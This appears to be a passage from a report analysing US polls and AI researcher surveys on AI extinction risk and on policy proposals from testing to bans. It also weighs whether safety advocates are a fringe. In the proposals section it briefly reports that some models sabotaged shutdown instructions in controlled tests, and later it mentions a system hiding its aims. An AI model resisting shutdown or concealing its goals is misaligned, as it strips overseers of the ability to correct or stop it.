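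Alternatively, people may believe in a danger but give it little weight because they feel unable to affect it. Someone in San Francisco may think a major earthquake likely in his lifetime but, since he can't prevent one by voting, still complain mainly about rents when a pollster asks about the city's problems. Americans seem to think about nuclear war similarly. In the 2023 survey by Rethink Priorities, respondents chose it far more often than AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, but in September 2026 only 2 per cent of Gallup's respondents named war in general, or the fear of it, as the country's most important problem.

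People also neglect problems that seem abstract. In an October 2026 poll by The Center Square, a news service, 46 per cent of registered voters put inflation among their top three issues. Only 13 per cent chose the national debt and government spending, though the government spent more on interest than on defence that year. Karlyn Bowman, who has studied public opinion since the 1970s, said that everyone feels rising prices, but people don't think about government debt in their daily lives.

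Voters may not have known how to act on their fear of AI. In July 2026, 51 per cent of adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party on AI policy. Even a voter who cares a great deal about AI can't easily use it to choose between two candidates if she thinks both are wrong about it.

If people give AI a low priority because the danger seems remote, a disaster could change that quickly. In the month after the attacks of 11 September 2001, 46 per cent of Americans told Gallup that terrorism was their top concern, but by August 2026 less than 1 per cent did, according to GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans' top concern* (2026). The share naming an economic problem rose from 17 per cent in January 2007 to 86 per cent in February 2009, during the financial crisis. Jain sees a parallel with abortion. Polls had shown that Americans opposed ending *Roe v. Wade*,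 the ruling that protected abortion rights nationwide, but they did not show how badly ending it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it in 2022. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the poll with Jain, worried that it would take a crisis to make AI a priority for the public.

Each explanation is probably true of some people. The Argument's figures are more consistent with a barely held belief, because even people who felt powerless to prevent extinction would probably care more than average about AI's other effects, and so rank it higher. But the poll ended before the Hugging Face break-in, and voters who gave little thought to AI in June may have taken it more seriously by November. Following the same people over time would be a better test. A barely held belief should weaken as news coverage declines, while people who had felt powerless should rank AI higher once a party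 offers a remedy they trust.

If most people barely believe in the danger from AI, advocates can't claim to speak for them. The advocates would then stand out for how much the danger matters to them, and by that standard they were a fringe in numbers in June 2026, when only about 2 per cent of voters both expected extinction and considered AI a top issue. If people do believe in the danger but feel powerless, the advocates are not a fringe in numbers, because they differ from millions of other Americans mainly in thinking they can do something about it.

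A low ranking among public concerns doesn't by itself justify calling AI safety advocates a fringe. Few people would call campaigners on either side of the abortion debate a fringe, although they care far more about the issue than most of the voters who agree with them. Only 1 per cent of Americans named abortion when Gallup asked about the country's most important problem.

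## What the public wants done and what advocates propose

People who seldom think about AI still tell pollsters what they want done about it. Their answers help determine whether the fringe label fits AI safety advocates, who could share the public's fears and still hold fringe positions if hardly anyone wants the remedies they propose.

### The proposals, from mildest to strongest

The mildest proposal is independent testing, in which people outside a company check its most capable models for dangerous abilities before release. It has support well beyond the AI safety movement. By June 2026, government experts were already testing some models with the companies' agreement, and some White House officials were considering a more formal review, according to background information given to voters in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026).

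Mandatory standards go further because companies have to meet them even if they disagree. Khoriaty, the picnic guest who wanted heavy regulation, would presumably want at least these standards. The next proposal is to deliberately slow the pace of development, which the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all endorsed in September.

Under a pause, companies would stop building more powerful AI systems for a fixed time or until they meet some condition. In 2023 Elon Musk and a group of technology experts called for a six-month pause, according to The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* (2023). PauseAI and Senators Sanders and Warren want a pause now. In March 2026 Sanders also introduced the U.S. Senate's *S. 4214* (2026), a bill that would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI.

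The strongest proposal is a ban on superintelligence, either conditional or permanent. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. Hinton, Bengio and Bannon signed it. Sanders and Casar want a permanent ban, and Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to demand one outright.

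*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes a bill that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules and begun reviewing models. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolution. The United States would seek agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere else.

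The bill might affect current systems as well as future ones, because it would also ban AI with dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands. Some current models have sabotaged shutdown instructions in controlled tests, according to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* says the agency would supervise the removal of such abilities, so a company might be able to keep a model by removing them.

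### Testing and mandatory standards

In a Quinnipiac University poll in late September 2026, 91 per cent of American adults said it was important for the country to establish guardrails for AI. "Guardrails" is a vague term, but 86 per cent also supported a specific requirement that AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Nine per cent opposed it.

The many Americans who think AI is developing too fast would consider slower development a benefit. A survey question would test support for standards harder if it mentioned a delay to something people want from AI. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 83 per cent of respondents thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop AI as capable as human experts. Some of them might hesitate over standards that delayed a cure.

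In the October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Most Democrats and most Republicans agreed. But people who share this goal can disagree about whether it requires a new agency, a pause or nothing beyond what companies already do.

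In a June and July survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked whether the government had done too little or too much to regulate AI (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Sixty-eight per cent chose "too little", including 80 per cent of Democrats and 58 per cent of Republicans, and 8 per cent chose "too much". The overall share choosing "too little" was 65 per cent in the spring, and the three-point rise could be due to chance.

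People who are hopeful about AI often want more regulation too. In the spring survey, 43 per cent of those who expected AI's impact on the country to be very positive still thought the government had done too little, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026).

Americans want this regulation from the government, but two-thirds had little or no confidence in its ability to regulate AI, according to the University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact*. They also seem to disagree about who should be in charge. In a December 2025 poll described in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 28 per cent of registered voters chose the technology industry, 26 per cent state governments, 24 per cent Congress and 11 per cent the president.

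The industry came first partly because Fox split the government into three answer options. In total, 61 per cent chose some part of government, almost the same as the 62 per cent who preferred government-led to company-led safety standards in the AI Policy Institute's poll.

### The AI Policy Institute's paired choices

Most polls measure whether people approve of a proposal. The AI Policy Institute also tried to find out which proposals people prefer. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels on 10 and 11 June 2026, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

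The main questions compared three approaches in pairs. The first was no regulation, with users responsible for any illegal activity. The second was mandatory guardrails for the most advanced models. The third was a temporary ban on building anything more powerful than current systems until research showed it would be safe.

Voters preferred guardrails to no regulation by 78 to 8 per cent, and guardrails to a ban by 66 to 21. They preferred a ban to no regulation by 63 to 17. Even Republicans preferred a ban to no regulation, by 56 to 24, although Trump opposes slowing AI down. Guardrails beat both alternatives in direct contests, and the mathematician Condorcet argued that an option that beats every rival this way has the best claim to be the majority's choice.

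The AI Policy Institute writes that it presented regulation "with the counterargument attached", which is true of several questions but not of these three. Voters read that the guardrails in the question would stop people from using AI to create bioweapons and stop AI from evading human control, but they read nothing about the drawbacks of these guardrails or the benefits of no regulation, such as cheaper products or faster medical research.

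Other questions in the poll did include objections. The table compares some of them with the most popular choice, using the full wording published by the AI Policy Institute.

| Proposal | Objection in the question | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory guardrails, rather than no regulation | None | 78% | 8% |
| Cybersecurity requirements for AI companies | Costly compliance and slower development | 70% | 14% |
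| Formal safety review before release | Red tape, slower innovation and too much government control | 65% | 19% |
| Government testing for national security risks | Government influence over companies and slower American development | 59% | 23% |
| Safety standards shared with other countries | Slower progress while China develops AI without restrictions | 55% | 26% |

All five proposals keep majority support, but opposition is two to three times as high when the question includes an objection. The proposals also differ, which may explain some of the gap. For example, a voter could support guardrails but dislike letting other countries help write them.

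The choice between guardrails and a ban also assumes that guardrails would work, which many advocates reject. If Hubinger is right that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, no law can make the company install a guardrail it doesn't know how to build, and the guardrails that 66 per cent chose may not be available. But the wording favoured the ban just as much, since it didn't mention how the government would enforce one or what China would do in the meantime.

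The highest figures in the poll are less reliable. Eighty-six per cent agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", and 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. Both questions asked whether respondents agreed or disagreed with a statement, so acquiescence bias probably raised the figures. Eighty-four per cent agreed with another statement, which combined the claim that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI with the demand that Congress deal with it, so respondents who accepted only one part could not say so.

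### Slowing down and pausing

Most American voters wanted AI development to slow down long before September 2026. In August 2023, Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute in which 72 per cent of voters wanted to slow development and 8 per cent wanted to speed it up. According to Vox, the idea of a slowdown had been practically taboo within the industry only months earlier. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark thought the poll showed a gap between elite and popular opinion.

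More recent polls mostly agree. In February 2026, 63 per cent of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly, according to the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In September, 55 per cent told Reuters and Ipsos that slowing down would be good and 13 per cent that it would be bad, The Straits Times reported. Nearly a third were unsure or gave no answer, so people may feel that AI is moving too fast without being sure that anyone should act.

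Support for a pause varies far more, from about a fifth to nearly two-thirds. The table lists five results from highest to lowest. The first comes from the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), which summarises a survey that Bryson Gillette ran for the institute. The table includes the AI Policy Institute's "ban" because it is temporary, and most advocates would call that a pause.

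| Poll | What people could choose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | Support or oppose an immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe | 64% support |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| Politico and Public First, September 2026 | Pause or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
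| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Four options for the pace of development | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Temporary ban or mandatory guardrails | 21% ban, 66% guardrails |

Many people support a pause when the alternative is to carry on as before or have no rules, but few do when they can choose something milder. Someone who most wants safety standards, but prefers a pause to nothing, would contribute to both the 63 per cent and the 66 per cent. If the same voters answered both of the AI Policy Institute's questions, at least 42 per cent of them chose the ban over no regulation but did not choose it over guardrails.

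Advocates can therefore say truthfully that most voters would rather have a pause than no regulation, although critics are also right that most voters would rather have something else. The more relevant comparison depends on what Congress does. A pause is a minority position while Congress is considering a law on standards, but the choice between a pause and no regulation becomes more realistic if Congress passes nothing.

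The Politico result is harder to explain, because support for a pause fell short of half even though the only alternative was "continue". Respondents could also say they didn't know, and 22 per cent did. The poll took place just after Amodei's essay, while Trump was attacking the warnings as a hoax, so there were reasons in the news for either answer. The Blaze reports that Harris voters preferred a pause by 58 to 28 per cent, while Trump voters were nearly evenly divided, at 44 to 40.

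CBS News found that month that Americans preferred slowing AI down to stopping it completely, which very few wanted. Callender's demand for a complete stop is far from common opinion, though it covers only the most advanced systems, whereas CBS asked about AI in general.

### Falling behind China

The most common objection to slowing down is that China would take the lead. Several pollsters have included foreign competition in their questions, and respondents have usually favoured caution by a wide margin. In the Fox News poll, eight in ten voters preferred careful development, while two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. In the Reuters and Ipsos poll, 73 per cent thought it more important to develop AI safely and responsibly than to stay ahead of the rest of the world, and 23 per cent thought the opposite.

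Both questions made caution easy to choose. Few people want to say they are against being careful or responsible. Respondents were also not told that the United States would fall behind, so they could assume that a careful country would still win.

In a CBS News poll, most Americans said the country must develop AI faster than China, though they also wanted to slow development down. The United States could do both if its lead is large enough to give some of it up, or if China slows down too. Otherwise people will have to give up one of these goals, and the polls don't show which they would choose.

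People in the Associated Press poll rated each goal separately. About eight in ten thought keeping AI under human control was highly important, but slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Republicans cared more about competition than Democrats did.

An agreement with other countries would avoid the dilemma, and both Gunasekaran and Sanders want one. But such an agreement was the least popular proposal in the AI Policy Institute's table, and Republicans supported it by only 49 to 33 per cent. None of these polls included a question on whether the United States should pause even if China refused to. That is the hardest case, and the one critics such as Mike Johnson have in mind.

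### Polls by campaign groups

The AI Policy Institute describes its polling as independent research, but its *New Polling* (2026) also speaks of educating policymakers and the public about an "urgent need". Both the institute and the Future of Life Institute gain when a poll shows that voters want regulation, so it is reasonable to suspect their results.

The Future of Life Institute's figures are close to those of other pollsters on similar questions. The institute found 73 per cent support for slow, heavily regulated development. The Axios Harris poll, a commercial survey, found 77 per cent in favour of getting AI right even if progress was slower, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025). The institute also found 64 per cent support for a pause, only slightly above the 58 to 61 per cent that YouGov found when it tested different wordings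 in 2023.

Support for AI safety requirements was highest in Quinnipiac University's polling, in which 86 per cent favoured independent standards, perhaps because "independent" appeals to people who distrust both companies and the government. *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), published by the progressive campaign group Demand Progress, reported that 76 per cent of adults thought companies should have to prove their systems safe before release. The AI Policy Institute found 71 per cent support for mandatory safety tests.

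A poll's sponsor influences which questions people answer and which results reach the headlines. The AI Policy Institute put its guardrails in first place and presented the 63 per cent who chose a ban as mainly rejecting the absence of rules. A group that wanted a ban could have published only that question. One of the institute's headings claims that every oversight measure it tested had at least 65 per cent support among Republicans. In its full results, only 61 per cent of Republicans preferred government-led standards, and fewer than half supported shared international standards.

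Respondents to the Future of Life Institute's survey also read a description of superhuman AI before giving their views on it. The description covered both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks", but respondents also read that many researchers expected AI to progress from expert to superhuman level within months or even weeks. Few people would have had that possibility in mind when they answered Quinnipiac's poll.

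That survey also let people support several approaches at once, even contradictory ones. Among people who work in AI, 52 per cent supported unrestricted development, but heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, so at least a few must have supported both. The 64 per cent who backed a pause probably include people who would have been satisfied with much less.

### A temporary or permanent ban

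The Future of Life Institute's survey is the best guide to opinion on banning superintelligence, because it separated support for a temporary ban from support for a permanent one. Sixty-four per cent of respondents thought companies should either never develop superhuman AI or wait until it is proven safe and controllable. Bryson Gillette reports that 30 per cent chose "never", so about 34 per cent would allow it once that was proven.

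The institute's statement is close to majority opinion by this measure, while the permanent ban that Sanders and Casar propose has less than half as much support. The difference may matter little for now, since nobody has proved that a superintelligent system would be safe, but it would matter a great deal if a company claimed to have such a proof. Soares would probably reject the proof and Jensen Huang might accept it, so voters who had agreed on the condition would have to decide whom to believe. Survey respondents most often chose international scientific organisations when asked who should decide how to develop advanced AI.

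Voters are also wary of permanent bans on more ordinary uses of AI. The Argument found that they opposed banning automation in every industry it asked about except software engineering and manufacturing.

Leaving AI companies alone has even less public support than permanently banning superintelligence. Only 8 per cent of voters preferred no regulation to guardrails, and 16 per cent wanted to stop states from regulating AI.

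Sanders and Casar's bill combines proposals with very different levels of support. Most Americans would probably welcome safety rules and reviews of new models, which majorities have backed however pollsters worded the question. Americans are divided over a pause, and most prefer a milder option when given one. Fewer than a third want a permanent ban on superintelligence, even after reading about its risks.

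## What AI researchers believe

The Wall Street Journal called extinction by AI "a fringe opinion among industry experts" without giving figures. Surveys of people who publish AI research do give figures, but they measure different beliefs. One researcher may think AI will probably cause human extinction. Another may think it probably won't, but that the chance is too high to ignore. A third may have no opinion about extinction and still want more research on making AI safe.

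### The AI Impacts surveys

The figures people quote most often come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the latest survey, it emailed 19,874 invitations to people who had published in 2023 at one of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. They answered in December 2024, but the results did not appear until September 2026.

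The survey's best-known question was how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Disempowerment could mean that people survive but never regain control of their future. The median answer was 10 per cent. It was 5 per cent in the October 2023 survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and six colleagues.

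| | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in the analysis | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Median estimate of extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 10% |
| Average estimate | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Share who put it at 10% or more | 38% to 51%, depending on the wording | 51%, all wordings combined |
| Year by which machines have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | 2042 |

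The median makes the change look bigger than it was, since the average rose by only about 2 points. People usually answer such questions in round numbers. If 45 researchers in 100 say 10 per cent or more and most of the others say 5, the median is 5. If only six of those others change their answer from 5 to 10, the median doubles.

Researchers disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause human extinction or disempowerment. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that in the 2024 survey a quarter of them put the probability at 1 per cent or less, and a quarter put it at 25 per cent or more. That top quarter includes everyone who thought the outcome more likely than not, along with everyone who said 25, 30 or 40 per cent, so the belief that AI will probably cause human extinction is a minority view among AI researchers. Soares's near certainty must be rarer still, and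 probably deserves to be called fringe among experts.

About half of the researchers gave an estimate of at least 10 per cent, so Hinton and Hubinger, whose estimates start at about that level, were close to the middle of their profession in December 2024.

The researchers' answers are also fairly close to the public's. Rethink Priorities estimated in 2023 that American adults' median answer was 15 per cent and their average was 26. The researchers' figures were somewhat lower, even though their question was broader and had no deadline, which should have raised their answers. But the two groups were not on opposite sides, as scientists and the public were over genetically modified food.

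### Who replies

Nine in ten of the people AI Impacts invited did not reply, and those who did may have been unusually worried, which could have raised the average estimate considerably. When Kestin and Soares asked the self-selected audience at the Harvard lecture a question adapted from the 2023 survey, their average estimate before the lecture was 50.5 per cent.

In an online discussion, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano tried to estimate how much the survey could overstate researchers' concern. He supposed that worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as the others, in which case the roughly 40 per cent of respondents who put the risk at 10 per cent or more in 2023 would represent about 20 per cent of the field.

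The same assumption, that worried researchers were three times as likely to reply, would reduce the 2024 figure from 51 per cent to about 26. Suppose 260 of 1,000 researchers put the risk at 10 per cent or more. If 30 per cent of those 260 reply, and 10 per cent of the other 740, the survey receives 78 worried answers and 74 unworried ones, so 51 per cent of the answers are worried. A threefold difference is a lot to assume, and even then about a quarter of the field would be worried, which is too many to call a fringe.

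Katja Grace, who led all four surveys, has replied to this criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation did not make the exact subject clear, and AI Impacts paid people to take part, so they had reasons to reply other than fear. After the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues also compared response rates and found that they were similar for most groups of researchers. This is only partly reassuring, because a pollster can look up where researchers work or how often they are cited, but not how much those who never reply fear AI.

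The sample could also lean the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. The 2024 sample probably includes too few staff from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts found people to survey.

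Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined the 2023 invitation. He had read the questions and thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He argued that asking for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI might cause it. Sceptics can drop out of a survey in this way, though respondents could answer zero, and some did.

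### Wording and the meaning of a probability

Small changes in wording affected the 2023 results considerably. When the question mentioned people's inability to control advanced AI, 51 per cent of respondents put the risk at 10 per cent or more, the highest share for any version. The results are inconsistent as probabilities, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be likelier than extinction from AI overall. Different researchers answered each version, so individual researchers were not necessarily inconsistent. Psychologists have long known that people find an outcome more believable when they hear a story of how it might happen.

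The researchers' forecasts of progress vary even more. In 2024 they gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead about the automation of every occupation, they put the even chance at 2098. The two milestones sound nearly the same, and AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year difference.

Social scientists at University College London (UCL) think such questions are misconceived. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) complain that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had special access to the future. They also think that a probability reveals very little about how uncertain researchers are or how much they differ, and doesn't let researchers describe the risk in their own terms.

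Their objection is strong against anyone who treats 10 per cent as a measurement of the danger. A weather forecaster can check how often it rained on the days when she gave a 10 per cent chance of rain, but nobody can check an estimate of human extinction this way. Agreement on a number does not prove that it is right, either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the AI Impacts question to 241 AI models, whose median answer was also 10 per cent, with far less disagreement than among researchers. But the models learned from text that people wrote, some of it probably about these same surveys, so their answers are hardly independent evidence.

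The objection is weaker when the question is whether a view is fringe, because the answer doesn't depend on whether 10 per cent is correct. A researcher who gives that figure may be confused about probability, but she evidently does not find extinction from AI absurd. The surveys also show the disagreement quite clearly when people report the whole range of answers. Hanania concludes from that range that the field "can't agree on anything", so outsiders have no expert consensus to defer to. Critics who call the advocates a fringe among experts need such a consensus as much as the advocates do.

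### Greatest worries

O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed researchers in June and July 2024. They invited 99,516 people who had recently published papers on AI and related subjects, and analysed 4,260 replies. One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

Only 3.4 per cent of the answers mentioned existential risk. Malicious use came first, at 10.6 per cent, ahead of incorrect or inappropriate use (9.9 per cent), misinformation (8.8) and jobs (7.1). One researcher was worried about people using much "more 'stupid' AI" for their own benefit, not about rogue AI of the kind in films. Ananya Karanam, a member of the team, wrote in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the survey suggested they were not.

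That claim goes further than the survey does. Researchers could name only one greatest worry, and their answers fell into about 50 categories. Bias got 4.5 per cent and privacy 4 per cent, which doesn't mean that AI researchers are unconcerned about either. Some other categories are close to what AI safety advocates fear, including alignment and control (4 per cent), superintelligent or sentient systems (2), unspecified fears about safety (1.6) and disempowerment (1). Together with existential risk, these make up at most 12 per cent of answers, since the team could put one answer in several categories.

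The 2024 AI Impacts survey produced a similar ranking using a different method. Researchers rated how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. 83 per cent thought that false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46 per cent thought the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. Like the public, researchers worry most about what people will do with AI, but many also worry about loss of control.

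Advocates differ from most researchers in putting extinction first. If that is what makes someone an advocate, advocates were a small minority of the field in mid-2024, between 3 and 12 per cent.

### Optimism about AI

AI researchers are much more hopeful about AI than the public is. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 56 per cent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of American adults, Portfolio reports. In the UCL survey, only 9 per cent of researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, while 28 per cent of the British public had said so in an official survey the year before.

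Many AI researchers are both hopeful about AI and afraid of a catastrophe. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, about two-thirds of researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48 per cent gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Most of the pessimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely good one.

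O'Donovan and colleagues report that 41 per cent of the 2,352 AI scientists in another survey saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21 per cent of the public. A scientist who expects AI to cure several cancers, but sees a one in ten chance that it ends in disaster, would truthfully tell Pew that she expects a positive effect. She might also want strict rules, and Pew found that both experts and the public wanted more regulation.

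### Whether the risk calls for action

Even a 1 per cent chance of everyone dying would justify a good deal of effort to reduce it. About three-quarters of the researchers in the 2024 survey put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 1 per cent or more, so by this standard the advocates belong to a large majority. The field splits roughly in half if the threshold for acting is 10 per cent, and a survey cannot determine which threshold is right.

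Researchers' support for action depends even more on what the action is. AI Impacts asked researchers which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic about the future. Thirty-four per cent chose a faster pace, 29 per cent the current pace and 34 per cent a slower one. The share who wanted a much slower pace had risen since 2023, but only from 5 to 9 per cent. Many researchers must therefore have seen a one in ten chance of disaster and still not wanted AI to slow down. They may have thought that other precautions would work better, or that the benefits were worth the risk.

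Those answers are from well before the summer of 2026, and opinion may have shifted since. Playtech's Romanian article *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the technology site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Nearly four in ten wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), apparently describing the same survey, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop it. About 30 per cent thought it very plausible that self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33 per cent thought it somewhat plausible. With so few respondents, the margin of error would be about 10 points even for a random sample, so the survey is only weak evidence that support for slowing down has grown.

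In late 2025, 272 AI experts from various countries took part in a Delphi study, in which people give estimates over several rounds and can revise them after seeing others' answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the experts saw a more than 10 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2030 from each of 18 risks if companies and governments carried on as usual. A loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, and a single hurricane can cost that much, so the finding is less alarming than it sounds beside the AI Impacts results.

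The other group is national security professionals, including retired military officers and former senior officials. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) found that a majority of those surveyed judged the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe to be at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. This is unusually direct evidence that experts think the risk calls for action. However, the Future of Life Institute supported the survey, and the respondents know more about national security than about AI.

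Researchers agree far more about safety research. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 72 per cent wanted society to give it more or much more priority, which puts AI safety advocates clearly in the majority on this question. This is also the easiest of the three beliefs to hold, because a researcher gives up nothing by holding it and may gain a grant. Research that reduces AI's risks would include work on deepfakes or biased algorithms, so someone who thinks extinction is nonsense could easily agree.

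### Employees of AI companies

The July 2026 letter from AI company employees is evidence about people mostly missing from the surveys. Its 1,386 signatures show that concern about losing control of AI extends beyond the few people who resign. Some signatories may also have risked their standing at work, which makes a signature more convincing than an answer in an anonymous survey.

A petition can't show what share of a group agrees with it. If the leading companies had 20,000 employees, the 1,386 signatories would be 7 per cent of them. If only 5,000 employees had seen the letter, the signatories would be 28 per cent of those who saw it. The signatures don't show how many people read the letter and disagreed, or how many agreed but didn't sign because they feared for their jobs. Like the CAIS statement, the letter doesn't commit its signatories to any particular estimate of the risk.

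People who join these companies are not typical of the profession either. Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were founded to develop AI without a catastrophe, and so attracted many employees who already feared one. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, told Palisade Research that the chance of extinction was about 50 per cent. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said it was at least 10 per cent, which he called absurdly high.

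SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade has published 12 such interviews and admits that they are not representative. Palisade found people through its own contacts, and those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview. Another interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

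### Who counts as an expert

The figures depend on whom pollsters count as experts. AI Impacts surveys people who publish at the most competitive AI conferences. The UCL team also surveyed scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it, and 77 per cent of its respondents worked at universities or research organisations. Many of these people know a great deal about AI but have never worked on the largest models.

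In the UCL survey, researchers in companies were more likely than others to think that the public worries too much about AI's risks. This seems to conflict with the employees' letter, perhaps because most companies that use AI are very unlike Anthropic. An engineer who writes software for a bank and one who trains the world's most capable models may have very different ideas of what AI will be able to do in five years.

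People who specialise in forecasting have given much lower estimates than either. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median AI specialist put it at 3 per cent. Months of discussion hardly brought the two groups closer. A critic could reasonably prefer the superforecasters because they have a record to judge, though it is mostly in predicting elections and wars a year or two ahead. They also badly underestimated progress in AI, giving it a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did.

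Bender's complaint that reporters listen too much to the industry is partly about this choice of experts. O'Donovan and colleagues likewise want policymakers to hear from a wider range of researchers. They cite a finding from the sociology of technology that the people closest to a technology are often less certain about it than people slightly further away.

The risk of extinction from AI depends on how companies and governments behave as well as on computer science. A machine-learning researcher may know whether a system could learn to hide its aims, but she has no special knowledge of whether a company would heed her warning and switch off a profitable system, or whether China would keep to a treaty. An economist or a diplomat might judge those questions better, but would have to rely on her to assess whether the system was dangerous.
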